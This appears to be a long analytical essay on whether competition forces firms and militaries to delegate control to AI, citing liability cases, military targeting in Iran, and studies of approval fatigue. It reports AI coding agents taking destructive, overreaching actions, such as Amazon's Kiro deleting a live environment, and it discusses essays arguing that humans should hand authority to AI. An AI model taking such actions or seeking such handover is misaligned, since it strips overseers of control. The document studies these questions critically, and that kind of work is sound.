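Railway chose automation. Its customers already had 48 hours to undo a deletion made by hand, but an agent's deletion took effect at once. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway extended the delay to agents. Nobody has to approve an agent's deletion, but people can now reverse it, which gives them a form of control that takes almost no time. Replit similarly moved to separate its customers' test databases from their live ones, so that an agent experimenting on a test database could not destroy the live one.

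In 2024 Cruise briefly put human drivers back behind the wheel while it tried to regain officials' trust. General Motors then moved the technology into driver-assistance systems, which still require a human driver.

The cause of a 13-hour interruption to part of Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 is disputed. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that an AI coding agent called Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro normally needed approval from two people, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026), but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. Amazon says the fault lay with a person who set up those permissions wrongly, not with the AI. Even so, it responded by requiring a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

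Three months later, Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in a week, one of which locked customers out of the checkout for hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes an internal plan to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site. Ars Technica's headline was *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), but Amazon says it added no new approval requirement for engineers who use AI. It also says that only one of the failures involved an AI tool, which had drawn bad advice from an outdated internal page, and that AI had written none of the code.

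Amazon's review of access to live systems is therefore a clear case of a company putting people back into the process, unlike its sign-off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, which may leave fewer people to do the reviews.

These firms added a check, or a way to undo the damage, for the few actions that had hurt them, and none went back to having a person approve everything. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, though advocates of the displacement argument can reply that each firm also kept delegating.

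### Why a responsible person is worth paying for

Liability can move losses back onto the firm that caused them. When shippers absorbed $800 of each $1,000 error, Alder was $6 a quote ahead of Birch. Suppose shippers now sue Alder and recover the full $800 for three errors in eight. Alder's average loss rises from $4 to $10 a quote, which is what Birch spends on review, so Alder loses its advantage. Liability can therefore make Birch's employee worth her wages even if shippers don't recover their losses for every error.

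Courts have so far been unreceptive to the idea that a machine is responsible for its own actions. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. The airline refused to pay, and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. The sum was small and the ruling does not bind other courts, but similar claims could add up for a company whose chatbot handles a million conversations a month.

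Suppliers of AI systems can also be exposed to liability. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American case about software for screening job applicants, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that Workday, the supplier, could face discrimination claims as an agent of the employers that used its software. In 2025 she let the case go forward on behalf of a larger group of older applicants. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

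Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question. Lawyers mostly expect companies to be held liable. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, thinks jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as something the company should have foreseen. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that people will come to expect reasonable protective measures from any company that uses advanced agents. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors.

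The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make suppliers' liability stricter for software, including AI, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product will not have to prove that its maker was negligent, and in technically complex cases a court may presume the defect. But only individuals can claim, and only for harms such as injury, damage to personal property or loss of personal data, so the directive would not help PocketOS or a company that lost money on a bad freight quote. It also applies whether or not a person approved the machine's decision, so a supplier may protect itself more cheaply with better testing than with a human reviewer.

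If an insurer covers a firm's AI failures without asking how it supervises the AI, the firm has less reason to be careful. Some American insurers have instead moved toward excluding AI failures. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for the industry, published optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader one. Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI failures. A firm without cover bears its own losses, which strengthens market selection against recklessness among firms large enough to pay them. A small firm may take the risk anyway, because bankruptcy limits its loss.

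Some lawmakers require a human to make decisions when a mistake could be fatal. Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has allowed only a doctor or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or reduce care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Insurers may still use software to approve claims. The rule requires human review where a mistake hurts the patient, and because it applies to every health insurer in the state's market, a careful insurer doesn't lose business to a rival that skips the review.

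### A signature without control

A law that requires a doctor's signature can leave decisions with almost no human review. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna defended the process as a simple check of billing codes. If a doctor costs $200 an hour, a 1.2-second review costs about 7 cents and a ten-minute review about $33. If both satisfy the law, an insurer that pays for the longer review is at a real disadvantage, so competition can eliminate meaningful review even while a doctor still signs each decision. Arizona tried to close this gap in 2025 with a law that requires the doctor to use independent medical judgement. That is harder to enforce than a signature requirement, though records of how long each review took would help.

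Certification by a chief executive can be just as meaningless. American rules required Knight's chief executive to certify every year that its risk controls complied with the law. In March 2012, five months before the trading failure, he signed a document that said only that Knight had "processes" for complying, and the SEC found that he had not noticed the difference.

The same thing can happen gradually. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, Markus Nispel, an executive at the network company Extreme Networks, argues that as systems prove reliable and alerts multiply, approval becomes "a ritual without meaning". He proposes that people check outcomes instead of individual actions, and cites research in which 57 percent of IT leaders expected to remove humans from the loop within a year. His company has an interest in firms automating their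 networks, but his description fits the software reviewers who approved most changes without a comment.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the resulting problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argued, a nearby person can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened.

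In 2018 a test car driven by Uber's software killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and relied on a backup driver to step in. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, because she had been watching a television show on her phone. But people are bad at staying alert while a machine does the work, and Uber had designed a system that depended on her doing it. A firm that can shift blame to an employee this easily has less reason to spend money on real human control.

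Whether a responsible person is worth paying for therefore depends on her having the time, information and authority to say no. If she does, she reduces errors and gives the firm a defence in court, but otherwise the firm is only paying for someone to blame.

Liability could also add to the competitive pressure to hand control to AI. American courts have long held that a firm can be negligent for failing to use a better tool. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. The court held the tugs' owners liable even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Suppose an AI system comes to make one serious mistake in 1,000 medical decisions while doctors who overrule it make one in 200. A patient harmed by an overruling doctor could argue that the hospital should have followed the AI. Lawyers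 and insurers might then advise hospitals to stop doctors from overruling it.

The radios only gave the captains information, and the captains still decided where to sail. A court could likewise require a hospital to consult an AI while leaving the decision to the doctor, and it probably would as long as doctors improved on the AI's advice often enough. If they stopped doing so, keeping a doctor in charge would depend on lawmakers wanting one there for some reason besides safety.

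## Rivalry between states and military delegation

Many people think the competitive-displacement argument is strongest for states. A firm that does serious damage with AI can lose a lawsuit or its licence, but a great power at war has little to fear from courts and may face far worse from its enemy than lower profits. The selection premise holds among states only if forces that delegate to AI beat forces that keep people in control, and the losers then disappear or change their ways.

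### The case for compulsion

Military writers call a person "in the loop" if a system cannot act without her approval. Frank Kendall, while Secretary of the US Air Force, said, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Hill and Gerras (2024), professors at the US Army War College, quote him in their essay *Beyond Belief* and give the reasoning. They argue that future battles will move so fast that every human decision will hold up the rest, and that officers will cope by taking risky shortcuts that undermine the AI. They expect Russia and China to fear falling behind the United States and feel compelled to build AI that makes lethal decisions independently, even if they share some Western misgivings. Hill and Gerras think arms control will probably not stop them, so the United States should lead.

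Kendall said people could still watch what the AI was doing, but would lose if they tried to intervene. Supervisors who cannot intervene have no control over the battle, though they may have chosen its aims.

Hill and Gerras also give two reasons for delegation that have little to do with foreign rivals. Russia and China have shrinking working-age populations, and their rulers may prefer machines to soldiers who could stage a coup. Both reasons are plausible and make delegation more likely, but they don't show that competition compels it, because a ruler with these worries would automate his army even if nobody threatened him.

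Similar reasoning became official American policy in January 2026. In a memorandum to military leaders, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, declared that military AI is a race, that "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who issued it, did not estimate either risk. He ordered seven projects, including one to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. He wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also ordered the creation of a board that could waive any requirement not set by statute.

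By speed, Hegseth mostly meant getting software into use sooner, and he did not tell commanders to stop approving strikes. But the memorandum creates a kind of selection within the department. Future funding for AI systems will depend mainly on how much people use them and how they affect missions, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding. A critic writing for Inkstick, a foreign policy magazine, complained that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability, which is slightly unfair, since effects on missions count too. Still, a programme that adopts AI slowly can now lose its budget without any defeat in battle, because the pressure comes from the department's own expectation of losing a race.

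### Where seconds matter

Suppose a ship detects eight missiles 24 kilometres away, flying at 800 metres a second. They will hit in 30 seconds. If an officer takes 10 seconds to approve each interception, she has time to approve only three, and the other five missiles get through. A ship that fires automatically can try to stop all eight.

Militaries accepted this logic decades ago. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists weapons that can choose and attack targets under defined conditions without a person triggering each shot. They include the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Aegis system, the Army's Patriot missile batteries, and drones like the Harpy. Kendall is right about this kind of fight, although a crew still decides when to switch on the automatic mode and what it may fire at.

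Automation is dangerous even here. In 2003 Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American warplane, killing three airmen. But human approval is not reliably safer when the person has no time to think. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, as O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

Most military decisions allow more time. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan. About 140 analysts working ten-hour days could have given each target four hours of review in that time. Because analysts can work in parallel, this review need not have reduced the number of strikes a day. A four-hour delay matters a great deal for a missile launcher that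 drives away after firing, but hardly at all for a fixed target such as a bridge.

Some gains from speed also leave human authority unchanged. Brennan reports an Air Force commander's claim that AI cut the time to get threat warnings to American cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The pilot learns of a threat sooner and still decides what to do.

Speed helps least with deciding a war's purpose. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still fighting in November. Cooper says his forces achieved their military objectives in under 40 days. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

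### What militaries had delegated by late 2026

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each shot. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense reported. Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) tried to dispel the belief that the policy demands a human in the loop. That belief persists inside the Pentagon, where an official told NOTUS in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

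On 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered a rewrite of the 2023 rule within 90 days. The deadline passed in early September. On 16 September, Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 version as the rule.

The directive is Pentagon policy, not statute, so on a literal reading Hegseth's new board could waive it. Congress may close this gap. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft law that would make human judgment a statutory requirement, require that operators be able to intervene or shut a system down, and require the military to keep records of how systems select targets.

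The Pentagon has struggled to enforce its guidelines on responsible AI. The office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts in February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). Officials also told congressional auditors that AI projects do not always follow the guidelines closely (NPR, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

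The Iran operation, which began on 28 February, is the largest known use of AI in targeting. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first day using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. Anthropic's Claude provided an additional layer of reasoning within Maven.

The claims about speed are harder to assess. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House committee that Maven had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region from weeks to hours. Cooper said that processes that had taken hours or days now took seconds. The two men were probably describing different steps, and both had reason to praise the system. Neither compared the accuracy of the faster process with that of the slower one.

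Nobody outside the military knows how much human review the targets received, since there is no public figure like the one for Cigna's doctors. The Pentagon's own records may not show it either. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the department said it could not determine whether AI was involved, according to Tech Policy Press.

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. According to news reports citing American officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so AI's role remains uncertain. But if the cause was an old label on a fixed building, the speed of the war did not force the mistake, because an analyst could have checked the building before the war began.

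Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a person or a machine decides matters less than whether anyone checks the result afterwards. He also said that militaries rarely ask for AI features that would prevent harm to civilians. An army that shoots down its own aircraft suffers the loss itself, so it has a strong reason to prevent another. When it hits a school, most of the harm falls on other people, as the harm from Alder's bad quotes fell mostly on its customers.

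At the September hearing before a human rights commission of the House of Representatives, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn testified that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. She cited Ukraine, where AI has cut the time some decisions take from hours to minutes.

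Ukraine also provides the best evidence that an enemy can force delegation. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites reports that Ukraine's army uses loitering munitions, drones that circle before diving on a target, which strike without human approval in the final stage of flight. Crews usually approve strikes by such weapons, and the reports do not show how common the exceptions are. The army delegates because radio jamming can cut the pilot's link just before impact. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the success rate of drones from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs fewer than two drones for each hit instead of almost seven.

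This performance gap is very large, but there are ways to close it without removing the pilot. Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect. The cable adds weight and limits the drone's range, but it keeps a person in control until impact. In drones that do use guidance software, if the pilot has already chosen the target, the software takes over only for the last seconds of the attack.

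### A supplier that insisted on limits

In his January memorandum, Hegseth also ordered that contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use". Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, the Arms Control Association reports. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk and contracted with its competitor OpenAI, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

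The courts have disagreed about the penalty. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026).

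Trump's June memorandum made it a general rule that no company may be able to disable, restrict or substantially change a military AI system without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with firms that repeatedly violate this policy, unless they grant a temporary waiver.

Selection among suppliers is real and fast, because one customer can punish a firm within weeks. The Pentagon could do this because it had another supplier available. But it was using Claude in Iran during the weeks of the dispute, and Anthropic was still building some of the most capable models in November, so the company lost business but remained a competitor.

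The government argued that elected leaders and the chain of command should decide how the military uses AI, without a company having a veto. That is a reasonable position in a democracy, and the June memorandum also requires systems that officials can monitor and correct. But a supplier's refusal was one obstacle to fully autonomous weapons, and the government has now made such refusals costly.

### What happens to states that fall behind

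In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that 66 of the 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000 had disappeared, about three-quarters of them through violence. Most of the violent deaths came before 1945, and conquest has been very rare since. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were the most likely to die, even after Fazal allowed for differences in power. This suggests that selection among states depended a lot on location, not only on military strength.

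The war in Iran fits this pattern. The side with far more AI killed Iran's supreme leader on the first day, but the Iranian state survived. On the historical record, therefore, elimination cannot explain why states would delegate to AI. A defender of the argument can correctly reply that leaders fear losing territory or office long before their state disappears. Germany and Japan changed profoundly after 1945 without ceasing to exist. But then states hand over control mainly because they copy successful rivals, as Waltz expected, or because they fear a defeat that has not happened.

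A state's fear of falling behind its rival can be mistaken. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful, fewer than the United States. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviets then built a large force of their own.

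Beliefs about rivals' use of AI are no better founded. Trump's June memorandum asserts that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but the public text gives no evidence for this. Hill and Gerras infer what Russia and China will do from those countries' incentives. In 2024, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles on military AI and found that Chinese defence experts saw serious technical obstacles to using it. Their doubts do not rule out a reckless Chinese programme, but an American commander who assumes that one exists may hand control to AI to match an enemy that has not done so.

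Horowitz argued in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that faster weapons can destabilise a crisis because each side fears losing quickly and so has a reason to strike first or delegate more. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, compared the danger to the American stock market crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped to drive prices down and back up within minutes. Exchanges can halt trading when that happens, but nobody can call a halt between two hostile armies. If both sides speed up equally, neither gains an advantage and both have less control, as when both freight brokers drop review.

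Horowitz is nevertheless fairly relaxed about the coming revision of the directive. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. He has a point, since a commander gains nothing from a weapon that attacks its own side. But a system that is reliable in tests may still behave unpredictably when it first meets a rival system, because neither side can test its system against the other's beforehand.

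### Nuclear launch and blinding lasers

Nuclear weapons should put the most pressure on states to give up human control, because a missile can cross the world in about half an hour and losing would be disastrous. According to Hill and Gerras, American leaders assured the public during the Cold War that a person would always control the use of these weapons. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch a retaliatory strike if its leaders were dead, but kept officers in a bunker to make the final decision. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, whereas an automatic response might have started a war.

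States could accept this delay partly because they had invested in forces that could survive an attack. A country with nuclear-armed submarines can retaliate after being hit, so its leaders do not have to launch within minutes of a warning. The value of speed therefore depends on a state's other forces, and a government that wants to keep people in charge can invest in ones that would survive a first strike.

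On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, with no treaty or means of inspection behind it. Since then the American rules have become less certain. Guidance accompanying Biden's national security memorandum on AI had forbidden agencies to remove humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump's June memorandum cancelled both, and its public text does not mention nuclear weapons. A defence law from December 2024 still states that AI should not compromise the principle that launching nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The Senate committee's draft would go further and prohibit AI from deciding to launch, but it would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets.

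The ban on blinding lasers is an example of states showing restraint before a weapon spread. In 1995 they agreed to prohibit lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, although a Chinese company was already offering one for sale and the United States had been developing its own. Armies have not made such weapons a normal part of war. But they gave up little military advantage, since they have many other ways to disable soldiers and the ban still allows lasers that attack sensors. The ban is therefore weak evidence that states would keep requiring human approval in fights where waiting for it would mean losing a ship.

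## Whether delegation is forced or chosen

Governments and firms often say they use AI because of competition from rivals. Some would have delegated to it anyway because it is cheaper, quicker or less trouble. If people hand over control because they like the result, competition explains little of the delegation, and an agreement between rivals will not stop it.

### Two owners who do the same thing

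In the brokers' dilemma, Birch makes $36 a quote if both brokers keep review and $35 if neither does, but it gains $5 by dropping review whatever the other broker does. If Birch's owner likes having a person in charge and would give up $2 a quote for it, she still drops review, because the gain is larger. But she would vote for a rule that made both brokers keep it, because that outcome is worth $38 to her, compared with $35 when neither does.

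Now imagine an owner who dislikes having approvers and would pay $2 a quote to be rid of them. He drops review too, but the rule is worth only $34 to him, so he opposes it. An outsider who saw only the quotes could not tell the two owners apart, although competition forces only the first to drop review.

Four questions help to separate them:

- Do people delegate where they have no rival, as in households, monopolies and public agencies?
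- Does delegation follow a rival's move, or would it have happened at the same time without one?
- Do the people who delegate ask for a rule that would bind them as well?
- Would they take control back if their rivals did?

If Alder restored review on its own, even the reluctant owner would gain $5 by not following. She would go back only if both brokers had to, so a researcher should ask her whether she would take back control on that condition.

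### Delegation without a rival

Public agencies without competitors have automated decisions on a large scale. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare system used a crude computer calculation, later known as Robodebt, to estimate what people on benefits had earned, and removed most of the checks staff used to do. The scheme unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people. The government made the change to save money, with no rival welfare office forcing it to. Robodebt didn't use AI, but governments can use AI to save money in the same way.

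There is also evidence from private life. *Who's in Charge?* covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations and the researchers worked from summaries. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest, from none to severe, on three risks: that users would come away with false beliefs, let the AI make their moral judgements, or let it take decisions that ought to express their own values.

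Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate level of one of the risks, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software. In one group of severe cases, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner, received fully written messages with instructions on when to send them, and apparently sent them with little or no change.

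Users also seemed to like this. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers suggest this may show a weakness in training AI on people's short-term preferences, or "a robust human desire to defer".

This is good evidence that some people cede judgement without pressure from competitors. It cannot show how many do, because the ratings measure a risk. The researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values in only 0.018 percent of conversations, though they think the true figure is higher, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's over 95 percent of the time, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Software involves fewer personal values than romance does, so the gap between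 8 percent and 1 percent does not mean that competitive work protects people from deferring.

### How programmers loosen their controls

Programmers mostly work for firms that have competitors, but many choose their own settings. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval before each action unless the user changed that. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of those sessions, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for beginners.

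The most obvious explanation is that people learn what the agent can do, stop approving every step and watch for trouble instead. That would be a choice that keeps a fair amount of human control. However, everyone who had reached 750 sessions got there within about five months of signing up, and such heavy users may have been bolder from the start.

Anthropic also concluded that users give the agent less freedom than it could handle. If competition were pushing every programmer to delegate as much as they could, this gap should be small. But Anthropic earns more when people use its agents more, so its view of how much freedom the agents could handle deserves some caution.

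People loosen their control over AI partly out of boredom. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so the company tested whether people would catch a dangerous one. It recruited 1,053 paid testers and slipped one plainly dangerous command into each session. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. Refusals fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so programmers at work may be more alert. But the decline within a session can be explained without competition.

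Users were much more careful with the agent's plans, rejecting 39 percent of them. A plan is mostly about means, but it is closer to the user's goal than a single command. The higher rejection rate therefore fits the view that people give up execution more readily than goal-setting.

In August Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual and small-team subscribers. Many people will therefore have delegated approval by leaving a setting alone, without wanting to delegate or facing a rival. They can switch back, so the loss of control is mild, but a supplier's default can produce the same behaviour as preference or compulsion.

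Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. The freedom developers gave their agents varied much more between people than between kinds of work. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. When asked what would persuade them to allow more autonomy, developers wanted reliability, and in more than half of the answers they also asked for agents they could limit, observe or reverse.

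Those answers are about the agent, not competitors, which suggests that developers choose to delegate. But the question invited people to describe a better product, so a developer whose boss has demanded twice the output might answer the same way. Differences between developers may also reflect differences between their employers. The respondents were volunteers, and Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, rushed and suspicious ones.

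### Whether firms follow their rivals

A developer can feel compelled to delegate to AI even when her firm does not. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the technology chief ordered staff to double their output with AI. The developers had to satisfy their boss, but we can't tell from the order whether the chief feared a competitor or just wanted more software.

The timing of adoption by firms is easy to misread. When a better model comes out, two competitors may both adopt it because both want it, and the one that takes a week longer will look like a follower. Researchers need cases in which one firm got a tool earlier for reasons unrelated to its rivals. Anthropic's change of default might supply some, because customers on its Enterprise plan initially had to opt in, while smaller firms received the automated check automatically. If Enterprise customers that compete with those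 smaller firms dropped manual approval sooner than Enterprise customers that don't, fear or imitation would be the likely reason.

The evidence on firms is more ambiguous. In the survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, far more executives had cut jobs in anticipation of AI than because of AI already in use. They may have feared falling behind, but they may equally have wanted a smaller payroll and used AI as an acceptable justification. The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han can't distinguish forced from chosen delegation either, because every player had a rival and there was no comparison without competition.

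### People who think handover would be good

Davidson doubts that competition will push leaders out of power, and he also questions whether people should want to keep making decisions. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he calls humans selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and writes that it "could be a grave mistake not to hand over control to aligned AI". He thinks future leaders who saw human decisions as a security risk would have a reasonable point, and he compares leaving decisions to humans with letting a ten-year-old make big ones. He adds that aligned AI could increase people's effective control, meaning that more of what they want would happen.

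That sense of control leaves out the ability to refuse, correct and take authority back. In Davidson's comparison, people would be like a ten-year-old who never grows up to make his own decisions. All of this also depends on the AI actually being aligned, as Davidson says.

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, goes further and wants AI systems to make most high-stakes decisions. The essay argues that AI could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to cope with rapid technological change. The systems would first have to meet conditions that include stable preferences, a willingness to revise their values, a good record on smaller decisions such as running a company, and strong evidence that they have no hidden aims. The essay compares this handoff to representative democracy, in which voters already hand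 power to others. But voters can dismiss their representatives, and under the essay's proposal to give AI systems political rights, those systems might eventually outnumber human voters.

The point about speed is partly an argument that delegation is forced, since rivalry is one reason technology might change too fast for people to manage. The conditions would also be hard to meet in a race, where nobody wants to wait for the evidence. Someone who hopes for a careful handover therefore has good reason to fear a competitive one, and Bentham's Bulldog worries about amoral, profit-maximising systems taking over most resources.

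In November 2026, AI companies began arguing publicly about this question. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

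Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including one that treats delegation as a choice and one that treats it as forced. In February he said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, a preference that would apply even in a country with no rivals. The same month he argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first, a reason that disappears if the adversaries hold back.

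Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he said AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug, which is close to the difference between goal-setting and execution. He also said automation may need to slow or stop in some places, such as where AI helps build its successors without adequate human supervision. Axios stood by its report.

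The dispute was mostly about what people ought to want. Wang and Altman said they opposed a handover, but competition can push a company toward one even if its opposition is sincere, as the competitive-displacement argument predicts.

The argument can still hold if some people want a handover, but the remedies would change. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover. This is one observer's guess, not a survey result, but if it is even roughly right, some of the people best placed to resist a handover would not want to.

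### Inevitability as a reason and as an excuse

Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, described a different attitude in a lecture at Harvard in October. He said that people in the industry agree that AI will run more and more of governments and companies because they think this is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and he urged his audience to reject that view (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who called permanent rule by AI "not my preferred outcome" but saw no other option once superintelligence arrives.

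This employee fits the argument's description of someone who would prefer not to hand control to AI, although he is still helping to build the technology. People like him also complicate the question about common rules, because someone who believes no rule could work will not campaign for one, even if he would be relieved to have it. People's failure to campaign for rules is therefore poor evidence that they want the handover.

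The belief that nothing can be done is also convenient for AI companies and the government. In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, Rhodes (2026), who advised President Obama on foreign policy, calls this belief a myth. He complains that the companies say only the government can slow them down, the government says the market will set the pace, and both cite a race with China.

He may be right, but people who really have no choice say the same thing. The Staffordshire potters did in 1863, and they supported their claim by asking for a law against their own practice. A modern executive who blames competitors is more believable if he supports a specific rule that would cost his own company money. General appeals for caution, which Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all supported, cost a company much less. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin,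 2026) reports that Amodei made a similar complaint, accusing unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" without substantially changing what they build, and that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed. The same test applies to Anthropic, since it sells agents that work with less and less human approval.

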